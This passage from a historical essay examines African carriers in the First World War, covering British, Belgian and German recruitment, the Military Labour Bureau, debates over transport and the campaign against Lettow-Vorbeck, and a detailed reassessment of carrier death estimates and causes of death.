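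The ban had hardly been tested when German troops invaded and the war ended. The Watch Tower movement, an African religious movement that rejected colonial authority, attracted many former carriers. Yorke believes that the colonial state was close to collapse. Gewald argues instead that the war established colonial rule because officials and chiefs came to depend on each other. Both could be partly right, because officials gained more influence over the chiefs, but many of the people the chiefs had sent to carry no longer trusted them.

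### What refusal achieved

Carriers could halt a campaign more easily than they could improve their own conditions. Desertion at Mansu nearly stopped Wolseley in 1873, and the revolt on the Loango road cut off the French posts inland in 1896. Shortages and fear of revolt helped end the Kenyan levy in 1917 and compulsory recruitment in Northern Rhodesia in 1918. But the wage for new carriers in Kenya fell by as much as two-thirds in 1915, when the army needed more of them. In Northern Rhodesia, the price of some basic goods had roughly quadrupled by late 1917, and the British government still refused to pay for Wallace's plan.

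Carriers made a few gains. Officials in Northern Rhodesia paid bonuses on some difficult routes, and some Ila chiefs, who had little authority, had to pay their own people to go. In July 1917 the British in East Africa put carriers on the same ration scale as soldiers. Doctors and members of Parliament had also been pressing for better food, so this change was not due to carriers' resistance alone.

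Armed guards do not fully explain this weak bargaining position, because carriers often escaped despite them. C. Boyd-Cunningham, who commanded settler troops on the Rhodesian border in 1915, expected all his carriers to drop their loads and disappear at the first shot. Others ridiculed his proposal to send armed messengers with the convoys, because nobody thought the messengers could stop men from running.

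Distance from home made escape more dangerous, and a carrier who recognised few people around him probably found it harder to organise a protest. Recruitment from many scattered villages had a similar effect. But the caravan porters Rockel studied also worked far from home, and they bargained successfully because their employers had to compete for workers and could not conscript replacements. Once in the army's service, a wartime carrier who wanted more money could not turn to another employer.

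Officials also used chiefs as intermediaries, negotiating with them over the number of carriers and the rewards. The chiefs asked mostly for rewards for themselves. One exception was Chief Sagiri, who in August 1917 asked Wallace for higher wages for carriers as well as larger subsidies for chiefs. Wallace promised only to consider rewards after the war.

The ease of replacing carriers explains the early wage cut better than it explains the later refusals to improve terms. In 1915 Kenyan officials could expect the new law to bring in more carriers, while trained gun porters earned more than ordinary carriers. By 1917 fit men were scarce, but this led to raids and longer service and raised pay little. Local officials like Wallace could see the need for better terms, but departments in London controlled the money.

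The form of resistance probably mattered just as much. A strike would have kept carriers together and given officers someone to negotiate with. Deserters went home, alone or in groups, so the army lost their labour without having to offer them anything. Where the authorities could still find other people to force into carrying, they did so rather than make concessions.

### Forced labour or slavery?

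1914-1918-online calls the Carrier Corps "little more than a press gang" and gives wages as one of the few reasons not to call it slave labour. Wages are a poor test of whether labour was slavery, since some enslaved caravan porters had also earned them.

Two later international agreements better distinguish slavery from forced labour. The League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926 defined slavery by the exercise of powers of ownership over a person. The International Labour Organization's convention of 1930 defined forced labour as work that a person has not volunteered for and does under threat of a penalty.

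The second definition fits most conscripted carriers. The British did not claim to own them, owed them wages and were supposed to release them eventually. Coast porters who chose to work for 15 rupees a month were wage workers, as were the early volunteers in Northern Rhodesia. Murray's carriers also began as volunteers, but they became forced labourers when he kept them after their contracts ended. The slaves in Voulet's column in 1899 remained slaves even though they did the same work as other porters.

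A court might have accepted some conscription of carriers, since the 1930 convention makes exceptions for compulsory service of a purely military kind and for emergencies such as war. A colonial official might also have pointed out that Britain conscripted its own citizens as soldiers from 1916. But the Kenyan system spared people of higher legal status, and the government set the pay on the advice of settlers who wanted cheap labour for themselves. Military conscription also gave officials no right to hold a man past his agreed term without new legal authority, or to imprison his wife until he came back.

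## What happened when carrying reached its largest scale, in 1914 to 1918?

Pesek estimates that about 15,000 soldiers under German command faced some 100,000 on the British side and 15,000 Belgian colonial troops during the East African offensives of 1916 and 1917. The Allies could rarely use their advantage in numbers, because they could not feed so many people far from a port or railway. The German commander, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, wanted to tie down British troops that might otherwise have gone to Europe, so he could keep retreating as long as he held an army together. The British had to follow him, and their carriers had to walk farther each time he moved.

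### An invasion without a transport plan

Britain entered the war with no plan for a transport or labour corps in East Africa. A War Office scheme of 1897 had set out the obvious route into the German colony, from Voi on the Uganda Railway to Moshi, near Kilimanjaro. According to Hodges, nobody had recently tried seriously to work out what conquering the colony would involve.

This mattered less while the fighting stayed close to the border. After the failed landing at Tanga in November 1914, the War Office refused for a year to approve another offensive unless victory was certain. In 1915–16 the army built a military railway from Voi towards Moshi. About 2,500 men from the Taita district worked on it, and the army seems to have kept them for the rest of the war because of the skills they had learned.

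In February 1916 the South African general and politician Jan Smuts took command. He tried to encircle the Germans with fast-moving columns, a method that had worked in earlier South African wars. Samson (2016) explains in *East and Central Africa* that the terrain slowed these columns and tsetse made their animals unreliable. Even so, by early September Smuts held Dar es Salaam and the Central Railway, which ran from there to Lake Tanganyika, and in January 1917 his troops were on the Rufiji river, well to the south.

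By then the advance had stalled in the rains. According to 1914-1918-Online, the army had sent large numbers of South Africans home in November 1916 to recover from malaria, dysentery and malnutrition. In *World War I in East Africa 1916-1918*, Anderson (2001) considers the plan to conquer the whole colony wildly over-ambitious for the forces available.

Lorries could not make up for the lost animals, because rain turned the few roads to mud. In January 1918, about 700 carriers took a whole day to haul one convoy across the Chikukwe Swamp through more than two feet of water, according to a photograph caption in 1914-1918-online. Carriers also found little to eat in the areas the Germans had stripped.

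Smuts made the carriers' work harder by keeping his bases in the north. Even after he captured the Central Railway, his main base was still Mombasa, and his administrative staff stayed at Tanga. Samson notes that the army moved its supply lines to Kilwa and Lindi, two ports much nearer the fighting, only after Smuts left in January 1917. In the simple relay described earlier, every four extra stages on foot increase the food that must leave the base by about 42%.

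Smuts announced that only mopping up remained. His successor, Reginald Hoskins, spent most of his four months in command repairing roads and supply lines during the rains, and asked for more troops. The War Office replaced him at the end of May 1917 with another South African, Jaap van Deventer, who could use the repaired lines. In November Lettow-Vorbeck crossed into Portuguese East Africa, now Mozambique, with the soldiers who were still fit to march. The British then had to set up new lines inland from Port Amelia and other places on the Portuguese coast.

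### The Military Labour Bureau

Oscar Watkins, a district commissioner, commanded the first Carrier Corps in 1914. It had nine units of nominally 1,000 men each, and 3,576 of its carriers came from Uganda. In December the army formed separate transport corps for Uganda and the East Africa Protectorate and left Watkins in charge of only the carrier section of the East African corps.

The army made this section an independent body, the Military Labour Bureau, in February 1916. Much of its work had nothing to do with transport, and the coming invasion would need many more people. After the Belgians took Tabora that September, the Bureau also took over what remained of the separate Ugandan carrier force. In March 1918 it became the Military Labour Corps.

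The Bureau's depots registered recruits and later sent them home. Depot numbers, identity discs and fingerprints made desertion harder and helped the Bureau keep accounts for a very large workforce. Its pay department also handled cash for the entire British force. A statistical section issued lists of the dead. A family could collect a dead man's pay and belongings only if his name was on a list, so the relatives of men who had disappeared got nothing at the time.

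The gun porters among the first-line carriers also carried mortars, signal equipment and parts of mountain guns into action. Machine-gun carriers made up only about 3% of the people the Corps raised, according to *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18* (Hay and Burke, 2025).

Most of the others were second-line carriers, who carried loads and maintained the roads. The Bureau also used the word "carrier" for cooks, grooms, tailors, interpreters and personal servants, so its totals include people who seldom carried army loads.

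The Bureau did not record casual labourers in its main books. Chiefs and headmen supplied them for particular jobs, and each worked on a card for no more than 30 days at a time. Many did sanitary work in Dar es Salaam and other towns. Others took over from regular carriers on lines such as the notorious Duthumi road towards the Rufiji.

Watkins had little authority over the officers who used his carriers. He was responsible for more than 100,000 people but never rose above lieutenant-colonel, and the army turned down his request for promotion to full colonel. Officers outside his command persistently ignored the General Staff's rules on managing carriers. In April 1917 he had to resist an attempt by the Inspector-General of Communications, a brigadier-general, to alter rations locally. Watkins controlled the carriers' registration and pay but, unlike Colley in the Asante war of 1873–74, did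 not command the roads they used.

The Bureau's strength peaked in 1917. Hodges gives these numbers in the field, which leave out casual labourers and personal servants:

| Date | From British East Africa | From German East Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1916 | 30,369 | About 32,000 |
| 31 March 1917 | 40,065 | 35,897 |
| 30 June 1917 | 66,452 | 38,652 |
| 30 November 1917 | 51,394 | 54,504 |

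The number of carriers rose by about two-thirds in the first half of 1917, largely because of the mass levy. It then stayed at about 105,000 until November, but only because the British recruited more people in the territory they had occupied. By the armistice a year later, the Corps had 64,622 carriers in the field.

### The southern line and its canoes

General Northey's force, which invaded from Nyasaland and Northern Rhodesia, had its own carriers outside the Bureau. According to Samson, Northey made sure he had adequate roads and supply lines before he began an offensive. In late 1917 his force employed about 30,000 carriers.

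In Northern Rhodesia, the supply line from the railhead to the German border was 600 miles long, or about 50 daily stages of 12 miles. In a simple relay over that distance, with carriers eating from their loads, only just over 1 percent of the food would have arrived. The line could work because the army collected food along the way, and it had to feed the whole line from the base only once.

Canoes took over some of the carrying on a 400-mile water route that joined the Luapula and Chambeshi rivers through the Bangweulu swamps. The authorities registered 12,000 canoemen from the swamps and nearby rivers in 1916–17. The Z Historian's *Beasts of Burden (1914–1918)*, a popular history page, puts the number of canoes at 2,000. Traffic was heaviest in the dry season, though some probably continued through the rains.

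Historians disagree about how many of the territory's other carriers served at the front. Hodges estimates that about 50,000 men from the east and north-east worked for the army, 8,000 with the fighting forces, 30,000 on the line of communication and the rest as canoemen. Hay and Burke accept an official figure of nearly 41,000 first-line carriers who served outside the territory. Hodges also mentions a figure of 24,000 from a history of the Northern Rhodesia Regiment. Some of these writers may be counting everyone who served during the war and others a typical force at one time, but nobody recorded the exact numbers.

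### How many people did the British recruit?

Hay and Burke, historians at the Commonwealth War Graves Commission, went back to wartime records to count the carriers and labourers raised in East and Central Africa. Their main table gives these recruitments:

| Territory | Recruitments |
|---|---|
| German East Africa and Zanzibar | 204,858 |
| British East Africa (Kenya) | 186,689 |
| Nyasaland (Malawi) | 138,943 |
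| Uganda | 64,922 |
| Northern Rhodesia (Zambia) | 41,000 |
| Portuguese East Africa (Mozambique) | 10,931 |
| Total | 647,343 |

The Ugandan figure should probably be 64,992, which is the sum of its parts and appears in a later table in the same article. Correcting it would add only 70 people to the total.

German East Africa provided the most carriers, although the British could recruit there in large numbers only from the spring of 1916. Many of them had probably already carried for the Germans. Carriers from Kenya generally served longer and farther from home than others, so the number of recruits understates Kenya's share of the work.

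Larger totals usually include short jobs, and they often count engagements rather than people. Officials in Nyasaland reported about 200,000 recruits, but this total included 56,709 engagements of a few days, in which men, women and children cut wood or carried food near their homes. Most of the other carriers had served twice, and some three times or more. A report of January 1919 concluded that the true number of people was about half the official total. So Hay and Burke's figure of 138,943 for Nyasaland, which leaves out the short jobs, probably still counts some people more than once.

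In Northern Rhodesia, officials counted 312,891 carrier engagements between 1914 and 1917. Most of these carriers came from the north-east, which had a male population of only 119,606, including the old and infirm. Many people must have served several times.

Hay and Burke reach 692,506 recruitments when they add carriers who worked inside Northern Rhodesia and a small group from Southern Rhodesia. They list another 408,216 casual engagements separately, which brings the total to about 1.1 million, close to Hodges's total of over one million followers. In such a total, someone who carried food for a week counts the same as someone who served for three years. Hodges estimated that about half of the million were casual labourers or people on short contracts.

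Samson appears to have swapped two other figures. She writes that 45,000 German East Africans carried for the British and 191,719 people carried for the Germans. Hodges gives 191,719 as the number of carriers the British had recruited in German East Africa by April 1919, and 45,000 as the number of followers with the German forces in March 1916. Greiner estimates that around 192,000 porters worked for the Germans over the whole war, which is so close to Hodges's figure for the British that it may come from the same mistake.

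### Belgian carriers

The Belgians proposed a joint offensive in October 1914, but the British doubted that they could supply it. Belgian officers needed nearly two years to bring troops and equipment more than a thousand kilometres across the Congo before they could invade. Pesek reports that they recruited more than 139,000 carriers to work between the west coast and Lake Tanganyika. They planned for another 10,000 to march with the troops, and the British lent them 5,000.

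Uganda provided much of the remaining labour. According to Hodges, more than 70% of the carriers recruited there worked for the Belgians. Most were temporary "job porters", who numbered 120,000. Another 8,429 served in the more regular Congo Carrier Corps until it disbanded in December 1916. Uganda may not have supplied most of the Belgians' carriers, however, because the Congo supplied 139,000 and many of the job porters may have served more than once. Pesek estimates the total for the Belgian side at about 260,000.

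The Belgians recruited more people in the territory they occupied. The king of Rwanda, whom they suspected of favouring the Germans, promised them 5,000 carriers and kept his throne. Passing troops also abducted villagers, from children to old men, and made them carry loads that often included loot from their own villages.

In mid-1916 the Belgian advance stopped for weeks in country where the Germans had taken the food and destroyed bridges and railway lines. The Belgians later introduced stricter rules for recruitment, housing and supply, many modelled on those of the Military Labour Bureau, and assigned more than 1,200 soldiers to guard carriers. Even so, only two-thirds of the 9,120 carriers they recruited in the last year of the war reached the front.

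### German carriers

The Germans were better prepared than their enemies in 1914. Their companies had permanent porters, and their soldiers were trained to find their own supplies. About 20,000 people in the colony had worked as professional porters in 1913. The government had registered porters and plantation workers shortly before the war, and when European plantations closed, it recruited their labourers.

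For nearly two years the army drew on a network of food depots and carrier camps. The camp at Morogoro, a station on the Central Railway, held up to 20,000 carriers waiting to take loads to the front. They lived in about 100 crowded barracks, with some 200 men in each when the camp was full.

At its peak in March 1916, the German force had 12,100 askari (African soldiers) and 45,000 carriers and other followers. That was nearly four followers for each askari, well above the average of two carriers per soldier that Samson gives for the Germans. The force became leaner only as it retreated. According to Samson, officers almost rioted when Lettow-Vorbeck cut their personal servants from fifteen to six.

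The Germans lost this network when the Allies reached the Central Railway in mid-1916. By the end of the year they were short of ammunition, food and medicine. Lettow-Vorbeck had ordered maize planted in the south, and his troops also took local harvests. German commanders sent detachments ahead of their columns to seize food and people. At night the detachments surrounded villages, tied captives together by the neck and held them in thorn-bush enclosures. The Germans also forced captured Indian and African soldiers to carry loads, which violated the Hague Convention.

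Experienced company porters often replaced askari who had died or deserted, and captives then took over the porters' loads. When Lettow-Vorbeck surrendered in November 1918, he had 1,168 askari and about 2,000 porters.

### Did Allied transport failures keep the Germans in the field?

Pesek (2015) argues in *The War of Legs* that one of the main reasons Lettow-Vorbeck held out for more than four years was that the British and Belgians could not get their transport under control. They had more soldiers and weapons, but without enough carriers they could seldom bring them to the battlefield.

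Two missed opportunities support Pesek's argument. In 1916 the Belgians' supply troubles helped German troops escape encirclement around Tabora. In mid-1917 the British tried to surround Lettow-Vorbeck farther south but failed because they had too few carriers. The course of 1917 also fits his argument. After Hoskins had repaired the supply lines and the levy had brought in more carriers, van Deventer drove the Germans out of their colony within six months. But the German force was also shrinking, so better transport may not have been the only reason.

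The Germans also had serious transport problems. They no longer had a depot system after 1916, and a detachment under Theodor Tafel surrendered in November 1917 when it ran out of food. Lettow-Vorbeck survived partly because his army was small and he did not have to defend any particular place. A district that could feed 5,000 people for a week would feed 60,000 British soldiers and 180,000 carriers for only a few hours.

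More carriers would have helped the British but would also have needed more food. In 1917 the army could not find enough fit people in Kenya and Uganda, even by force. The failure was therefore due at least as much to Smuts's plan as to the way Watkins organised the carriers. A smaller force might have needed far less transport, and Smuts could have moved his bases south earlier.

Samson gives more weight to Lettow-Vorbeck's own methods. He broke his army into independent columns, generally avoided fixed battles and abandoned equipment he could no longer use. These methods would have worked less well against an enemy who could keep marching after him, so her explanation and Pesek's are partly compatible.

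Pesek's explanation fits 1918 less well. In July the Germans defeated Portuguese and British troops at Nhamacurra and captured enough supplies to restock completely and finally stop using their 1871-pattern rifles. More British carriers might have helped van Deventer catch the German column sooner, but the Germans would still have found poorly defended Portuguese stores along their route. Pesek's more cautious version is easier to defend for the war as a whole.

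### Cameroon, 1914–16

The Allies also relied on carriers in Cameroon, but they conquered it in about eighteen months. General Charles Dobell took the port of Duala in September 1914. According to The Long, Long Trail's *The campaign in Cameroon 1914-1916*, which reproduces his dispatch, he began with 4,300 West African soldiers and had 9,700 troops by November 1915. Other British, French and Belgian columns advanced from neighbouring colonies.

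Dobell's first attempt to reach Yaoundé, the Germans' inland headquarters, failed in June 1915 because of rain, sickness, German resistance and supply problems. The troops took the town on 1 January 1916, after a second advance in the dry season. Yaoundé was only about 130 miles from Duala in a straight line, and Dobell could use a railway part of the way. Both sides' armies in Africa also used motor vehicles where they could. 1914-1918-Online's *Science and Technology Africa* quotes a Nigerian who called the cars he saw in Cameroon "canoes on wheels".

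British carriers came largely from Nigeria, Sierra Leone and the Gold Coast, but those who served in Cameroon are hard to separate from those who later went to East Africa. Pesek gives 28,313 Nigerians and 11,918 Sierra Leoneans for East Africa. His sources include *Beasts of burden*, a study of British West African carriers (Killingray and Matthews, 1979). Hodges lists only 4,799 and 5,014 followers from the two colonies there. Pesek's higher figures probably include people who served in Cameroon or elsewhere.

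After the fall of Yaoundé, most of the German force crossed into neutral Spanish Guinea, where the Spanish interned it. Lettow-Vorbeck's nearest refuge was Portuguese East Africa, which was at war with Germany, so he could keep fighting there and live off captured stores.

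## How many carriers died, and of what?

About 83,000 of the carriers and labourers whom the British raised in East and Central Africa died during the First World War, according to Hay and Burke. Their estimate including African soldiers is 88,285. Officials recorded 50,930 of the carrier deaths, and Hay and Burke estimated the rest. Much of that estimate depends on what happened to 136,062 people whom the Military Labour Corps listed as deserted and missing. The columns of the conquest years left only scattered records, such as the one for the 1903 march to Sokoto, on which 48 carriers apparently died.

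### How 50,000 deaths became 100,000

Soon after the war, British officials estimated that between 40,000 and 50,000 carriers had died. The Watkins Report of 1919 listed 40,998 deaths among 406,914 East African enlistments, and Watkins thought that a death rate of 10% was "approximately right". He had no figures for the carriers of Nyasaland and Northern Rhodesia, or for several Ugandan units. Hay and Burke added the deaths officials had recorded there and reached a total of 50,930.

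In 1978 Hodges concluded that more than 100,000 carriers had died. The deaths in his table total about 94,725, including 42,476 men he labelled "missing presumed dead". Hay and Burke object that nobody at the time described these men that way. The government records behind the figure grouped men reported dead with deserters and missing men. Many later historians repeated the figure of 100,000, often without citing a source.

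The army deliberately mixed deserters with the missing in its records. It normally presumed a missing man dead after a time, but so many carriers deserted that a note of January 1918 called for the opposite rule, "presumption of desertion failing evidence to the contrary". The army could therefore record a carrier who died alone beside the road as a deserter.

Hodges counted as dead less than a third of the 136,062 men whom the Corps could not account for. He took his figure of 42,476 from a Kenyan government circular of 1922. His figure for Kenya is 13,748, about half of the Kenyan men listed as deserted and missing. According to Pallaver, 13,748 is also the number of Kenyan carriers whom officials had still not traced by March 1922, when they were owed £66,788. Hodges thus seems to have presumed dead the men who had not collected the pay they were owed.

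That is better evidence of death than an entry for desertion, but it is not proof. A deserter might have stayed away because he feared punishment or had never heard about the money. Some men had enlisted under false names. If the list included men already reported dead, Hodges counted them twice.

### The estimate for Kenya

Hay and Burke start with the men whose fate the Corps knew. It recruited 179,189 people in Kenya and listed 27,794 of them as deserted and missing, which leaves 151,395. The Corps recorded 25,891 deaths, or 17.1% of those 151,395. Hay and Burke then assume that the missing men died at the same rate:

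17.1% × 27,794 = 4,753.

This brings the Kenyan total to 30,644. The same calculation gives 13,949 additional deaths for German East Africa, 426 for Uganda and 184 for Zanzibar. With Kenya's additional deaths included, these come to 19,312. Hay and Burke class the other 116,750 missing men as deserters who survived.

| Part of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Recorded deaths of carriers | 50,930 |
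| Recorded deaths of African soldiers | 5,125 |
| Missing carriers presumed dead | 19,312 |
| Influenza among Military Labour Corps carriers | 3,735 |
| Influenza among carriers of Northey's force | 2,023 |
| Influenza among casual labourers | 3,863 |
| Units with missing or doubtful death figures | 3,297 |
| Total | 88,285 |

The units in the second-last row include the first Carrier Corps of 1914, some smaller Ugandan units and the carriers of Northern Rhodesia. Hay and Burke applied death rates from comparable groups to them. This probably gives too low a figure for the first Carrier Corps. They estimate that 522 of its 3,576 Ugandans died, or 14.6%, while Hodges reports that 23% died within three months, which would be about 820. Ugandan officials recorded only a combined total of 1,526 dead or invalided, which is compatible with either number.

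### Did missing men die at the same rate?

Some evidence suggests that the missing died less often than other carriers. Many deserters left early and spent less time in the conditions that killed carriers. Watkins believed that most deserters of 1914–15 had found work with European or Indian employers to avoid being conscripted again, and that most local men who deserted later had reached home. About three-quarters of the missing came from German East Africa, where the army often operated close to their villages.

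On the other hand, unrecorded deaths ended up in this category by default. Hospital deaths were usually recorded, but the death of a man who collapsed on the march might not be. Kenyans who deserted in the south of German East Africa also had a long and dangerous walk home.

In December 1919 Kenya's acting governor, Charles Bowring, assumed that about half of the colony's missing men, or 14,000, had died. Hay and Burke think he took his rate from the records of machine-gun carriers and wrongly left out those known to have survived. For example, if 20 out of 100 men died, 60 came home and 20 disappeared, the death rate among men whose fate is known is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Leaving out the survivors but including the missing raises it to 20 out of 40, or 50%.

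If Hay and Burke have reconstructed Bowring's method correctly, he made a mistake, but his answer could still be close to the truth. The 13,748 untraced Kenyans were owed nearly £5 each on average. At the ordinary carrier's wage, that is roughly eight to fifteen months' pay, depending on the exchange rate. Men who ran away in their first weeks would have been owed less. Many of the untraced men had probably served for a long time, and after 1916 long service usually meant service far from Kenya. The figure of 4,753 therefore looks low.

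The estimate for German East Africa may be too high. If only 5% of the missing there died, the overall total falls by about 8,800. If half of the missing Kenyans died, it rises by about 9,100. These changes almost cancel out, so the total could be about right even if the figures for the two territories are wrong.

The total would be about 69,000 if none of the missing had died and about 205,000 if all of them had, but neither figure is believable. Some historians have suggested 300,000 deaths or more, but they based this on "wastage", a military term that covers everyone who leaves a force, including those who are discharged.

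### The influenza deaths

The influenza pandemic reached the carriers as the war was ending. Hay and Burke could not find its effects in Watkins's tables, so they estimated the deaths from the civilian death rate, which one study puts at 57.8 per 1,000 people in Kenya. They applied that rate to the 64,622 carriers still in the field at the armistice, to about 35,000 people with Northey's force and to the casual labourers, and estimated 9,621 deaths.

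They deliberately chose a high rate. A study of Kenya's Coast Province found 25.3 deaths per 1,000, which would reduce the total to about 4,200. A British official's guess for one district in the south-west of German East Africa, 83 to 111 per 1,000, would raise the total to between 14,000 and 18,000.

The Watkins Report also charts "deaths per cent per annum of all porters in the field", which peak at 58.45% in the week ending 7 December 1918. Hay and Burke take this to mean that more than half of the carriers died in that week. They show that this cannot fit the other records, and leave the chart out of their estimate.

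The chart's title gives the death rate "per annum", which normally means the share of a force that would die in a year if deaths continued at that week's rate. On this reading, the deaths for a single week are one fifty-second of the figure. That gives about 152 carrier deaths in the week ending 16 November, rather than Hay and Burke's 7,893, and another chart in the Watkins Report shows about 150 for the same week. Their method also produces an impossible 944,462 deaths for 1917, which becomes about 18,200 when divided by 52. The annual reading is therefore almost certainly correct.

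If so, the peak week in December killed about 600 people in a force of 55,000. The match in November also suggests that Watkins's weekly count already included influenza deaths. His final totals may have included them too, in which case Hay and Burke have counted some of these deaths twice.

Pallaver reports that in July 1917 the MP Percy Molteno told Parliament that thousands of carriers were dying every month. The total of 18,200 deaths for that year averages about 1,500 a month, but deaths were highest in the middle of the year, so he may well have been right about the worst months.

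### Deaths outside the count

Hay and Burke did not try to count the carriers who died in German or Belgian service, or the people who went home sick and died there. Charles Dundas, a British official in German East Africa, wrote in November 1917 that he had seen "human wrecks" on their way home and was sure that many of them died.

1914-1918-online's *War Losses (Africa)* (2015) estimates that more than 154,800 labourers died in East Africa serving all the powers, but its British figures ultimately depend on Hodges. It lists 15,600 dead labourers from Belgian colonies and 6,400 from German ones. The German figure is hard to believe. If the Germans used around 192,000 porters in East Africa, 6,400 deaths would mean a death rate of about 3%, in an army that seized villagers and marched for two years without a regular supply of food or medicine. Hodges could not find out how many of the Germans'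 porters had died.

The campaign also killed civilians in large numbers. The encyclopedia gives a very rough figure of 365,500 civilian deaths in East Africa from fighting, rebellion and famine.

### What carriers died of

Very few carriers died in battle. In *Deaths and Statistics*, Hay and Burke (2026) collected the names of 3,422 dead from archives in Britain and East Africa. Disease killed 3,066 of them, and 56 died in combat or of wounds. Another 14 died in accidents and one from a snake bite, and the records give no cause for the remaining 285. The deadliest diseases were dysentery (1,082 deaths), diarrhoea (511), pneumonia (502) and malaria (365).

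These names are only about 4% of the carriers who died, and they are not a random sample. Many come from casualty returns based on reports from regiments and military hospitals. A man who died of hunger or exhaustion on the road was less likely to appear in these returns than one a doctor had examined. The sample is therefore better evidence of which diseases killed carriers in hospital than of what share died of exhaustion.

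Hay and Burke also examined 2,349 casualty cards for soldiers of the King's African Rifles, the main African force on the British side. The table leaves out deaths without a recorded cause.

| Cause | Share of carrier deaths | Share of soldier deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Dysentery | 34% | 8% |
| Diarrhoea | 16% | Not listed separately |
| Pneumonia | 16% | 26% |
| Malaria | 12% | 3% |
| Smallpox | Not listed separately | 12% |
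| Combat or wounds | 2% | 18% |

If the two samples are typical, about one in twenty Military Labour Corps carriers died of dysentery, compared with one in a hundred of these soldiers. Both groups served in the same country and often used the same roads, so climate alone is a poor explanation for such a large difference.

Soldiers still suffered epidemics. In the first three months of 1918, 315 men of the 4th (Uganda) regiment died, mostly of smallpox. Cerebrospinal meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord, killed both soldiers and carriers. It was endemic in parts of Uganda, and recruits from those areas brought it with them. The army imposed quarantine too late to save many of them and had too little cold storage for the serum that doctors used to treat the disease.

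### Food, camps and climate

Carriers received less food than soldiers until July 1917, even though they carried heavy loads on their heads. Pallaver quotes Molteno's figures of about 2,990 calories a day for an African carrier and 4,334 for a British soldier, so the carrier received almost a third less.

The kind of food mattered as well. Hodges reports that carriers could not properly cook even first-rate South African maize in the field. Boiling dry maize takes time, firewood and a large pot, and a man who reached camp late after marching in the rain might have none of these. Undercooked grain irritated the gut and made it harder to absorb food. The carrier staff eventually settled on rice because it cooked much faster.

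Other officers made this problem worse by changing carriers' diets without understanding the consequences. Watkins, who relied on advice from doctors and from officers with experience of South African labour, wanted fixed rules rather than what he called "the bad old lines of trusting to individual discretion".

Dysentery spreads when human waste gets into food or water. Contemporary reports blamed the carriers' intestinal diseases on contaminated food and a lack of sanitary organisation. The supply line probably helped to spread them, because large numbers of people slept at the same camps and drank the same water night after night. One sick man could infect the carriers who came after him, and they could take the disease to the next camp.

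Many carriers also had to work in an unfamiliar climate. People who survive childhood in malarial lowlands acquire some protection through repeated infection. Carriers from the cooler highlands had little or none, and many caught malaria when the army sent them to the hot, wet coast. Lowlanders sent to the highlands often died of pneumonia, which officials attributed to the cold. Crowding probably contributed too, since pneumonia was also the leading cause of death on the soldiers' cards.

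Each of these conditions made the others more dangerous. A carrier with diarrhoea absorbed less of a ration that was already too small, and a starving man had less resistance to pneumonia. Marching on weakened him further, but if he stopped he might lose contact with the people who had the food.

Watkins also believed that some sick men lost the will to live because they did not expect to get home. The Corps started breweries to add to the men's diet and to combat "depression and nostalgia". Ainsworth, who ran the mass levy, organised convalescent camps. From June 1917 the Kenyan government set up rest camps where returning carriers could get food, water and shelter.

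### Why some groups died faster than others

| Group | Share who died | Period or usual length of service |
|---|---|---|
| Ugandans in the first Carrier Corps | 23% | Three months in 1914 |
| Carriers under the Belgians | Almost 25% | 1917–18 |
| African troops under the Belgians | 4.8% | 1917–18 |
| Nigerian carriers | 20.4% | Not given |
| Seychelles carriers | 28.6% | Not given |
| Kenyan carriers, with missing men estimated | 17.1% | Often more than a year |
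| Nyasaland first-line carriers | 8.0% | Up to a year |
| Nyasaland second-line carriers | 1.0% | Up to six months |

Ugandan officials had reason in 1914 to expect illness and deaths among porters. In 1899 a large caravan had brought Indian troops down from Uganda, and three-quarters of the people in it may have died. Hodges took this figure from a memoir that Charles Hobley, the former provincial commissioner, published thirty years later, so it is not a firm count. Officials also knew that many Ugandan porters fell ill when their diet changed. The Ganda and Soga, who live near Lake Victoria, ate mainly fresh plantains, and their digestion suffered when they had to live on grain.

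The first Carrier Corps repeated the experience of 1899. Acting governor Wallis later said that 32% of its Ugandans had died, including deaths after they returned home. During the mass levy of 1917, officials recruited only in Uganda's Eastern Province, where people already ate grain. The death rate was lower but still about 15% among those whose fate the Corps knew, so a familiar staple food did not prevent deaths from other causes.

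Losses in two other Ugandan units varied with the kind of service. The Uganda Transport Corps listed 1,701 of its 38,310 carriers (4.4%) as dead or missing. The Congo Carrier Corps, which worked for the Belgians, lost 1,191 of 8,429 (14.1%). Its members probably marched farther, so the higher rate does not prove that the Belgians treated them worse.

The Belgian figures for 1917–18 are stronger evidence of unequal treatment. Carriers died at about five times the rate of African soldiers in the same army, even though both groups faced similar diseases and the soldiers also had to fight. The army presumably gave its soldiers more food and medical care, though differences in health at recruitment could explain part of the gap.

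Nyasaland's official death rate seems very low. Hodges divides 4,440 deaths by 195,652 recruitments to get 2.3%, though he adds that officials admitted to nearly 5% in 1917–18. The rate is low partly because it includes short local jobs, which Hay and Burke leave out. Of 43,809 first-line carriers, 3,487 died, or 8.0%. Of 95,134 second-line carriers and road workers, 953 died, or 1.0%. These deaths include some deserters who never returned, so the true rates may have been lower.

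First-line carriers from Fort Jameson in Northern Rhodesia fared much the same. Of the 12,427 the territory lent for operations with the Nyasaland forces in 1916, 983 (7.9%) died or went missing.

The Kenyan figures do not suggest that closeness to the enemy was the main danger, although the difference between first-line and second-line carriers in Nyasaland might. According to Hodges's table, about 12% of Kenyan gun porters and medical staff died, compared with almost 15% of ordinary carriers, not counting the missing. The army chose its gun porters carefully and gave them better pay and equipment, which may have more than made up for the danger of gunfire. In the much smaller Ugandan contingent, however, gun porters and medical staff died more often than ordinary carriers.

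Distance from home and length of service explain more of the pattern. Nyasaland's second-line carriers worked fairly close to home and knew roughly when their service would end. Kenyans had no certain release date after 1916. West Africans and Seychellois had come by sea and could not walk home. But distance was not the only reason for the West African deaths. Major Lyon, who commanded Igbo carriers from Nigeria, accused officers of the Nigerian Brigade of exceptionally callous treatment.

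The Kikuyu Mission Volunteers, a group of Kenyans, had a "significantly lower" casualty rate than the average for the Military Labour Corps, according to Hay and Burke, who do not give the rate. The Volunteers served from April 1917 to January 1918, which included the months when carrier deaths were highest. Their short service and partial independence within the Corps could each have helped, and the missions may also have sent healthier men.

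### How many deaths were preventable?

The share of recruits who died can be misleading, because someone who serves for two years has more time to die than someone who serves for six months. It is better to compare deaths over the same length of time. Among the Ugandans of 1914, 23% died in three months. If a force kept losing people at that rate, only about a third would be alive after a year.

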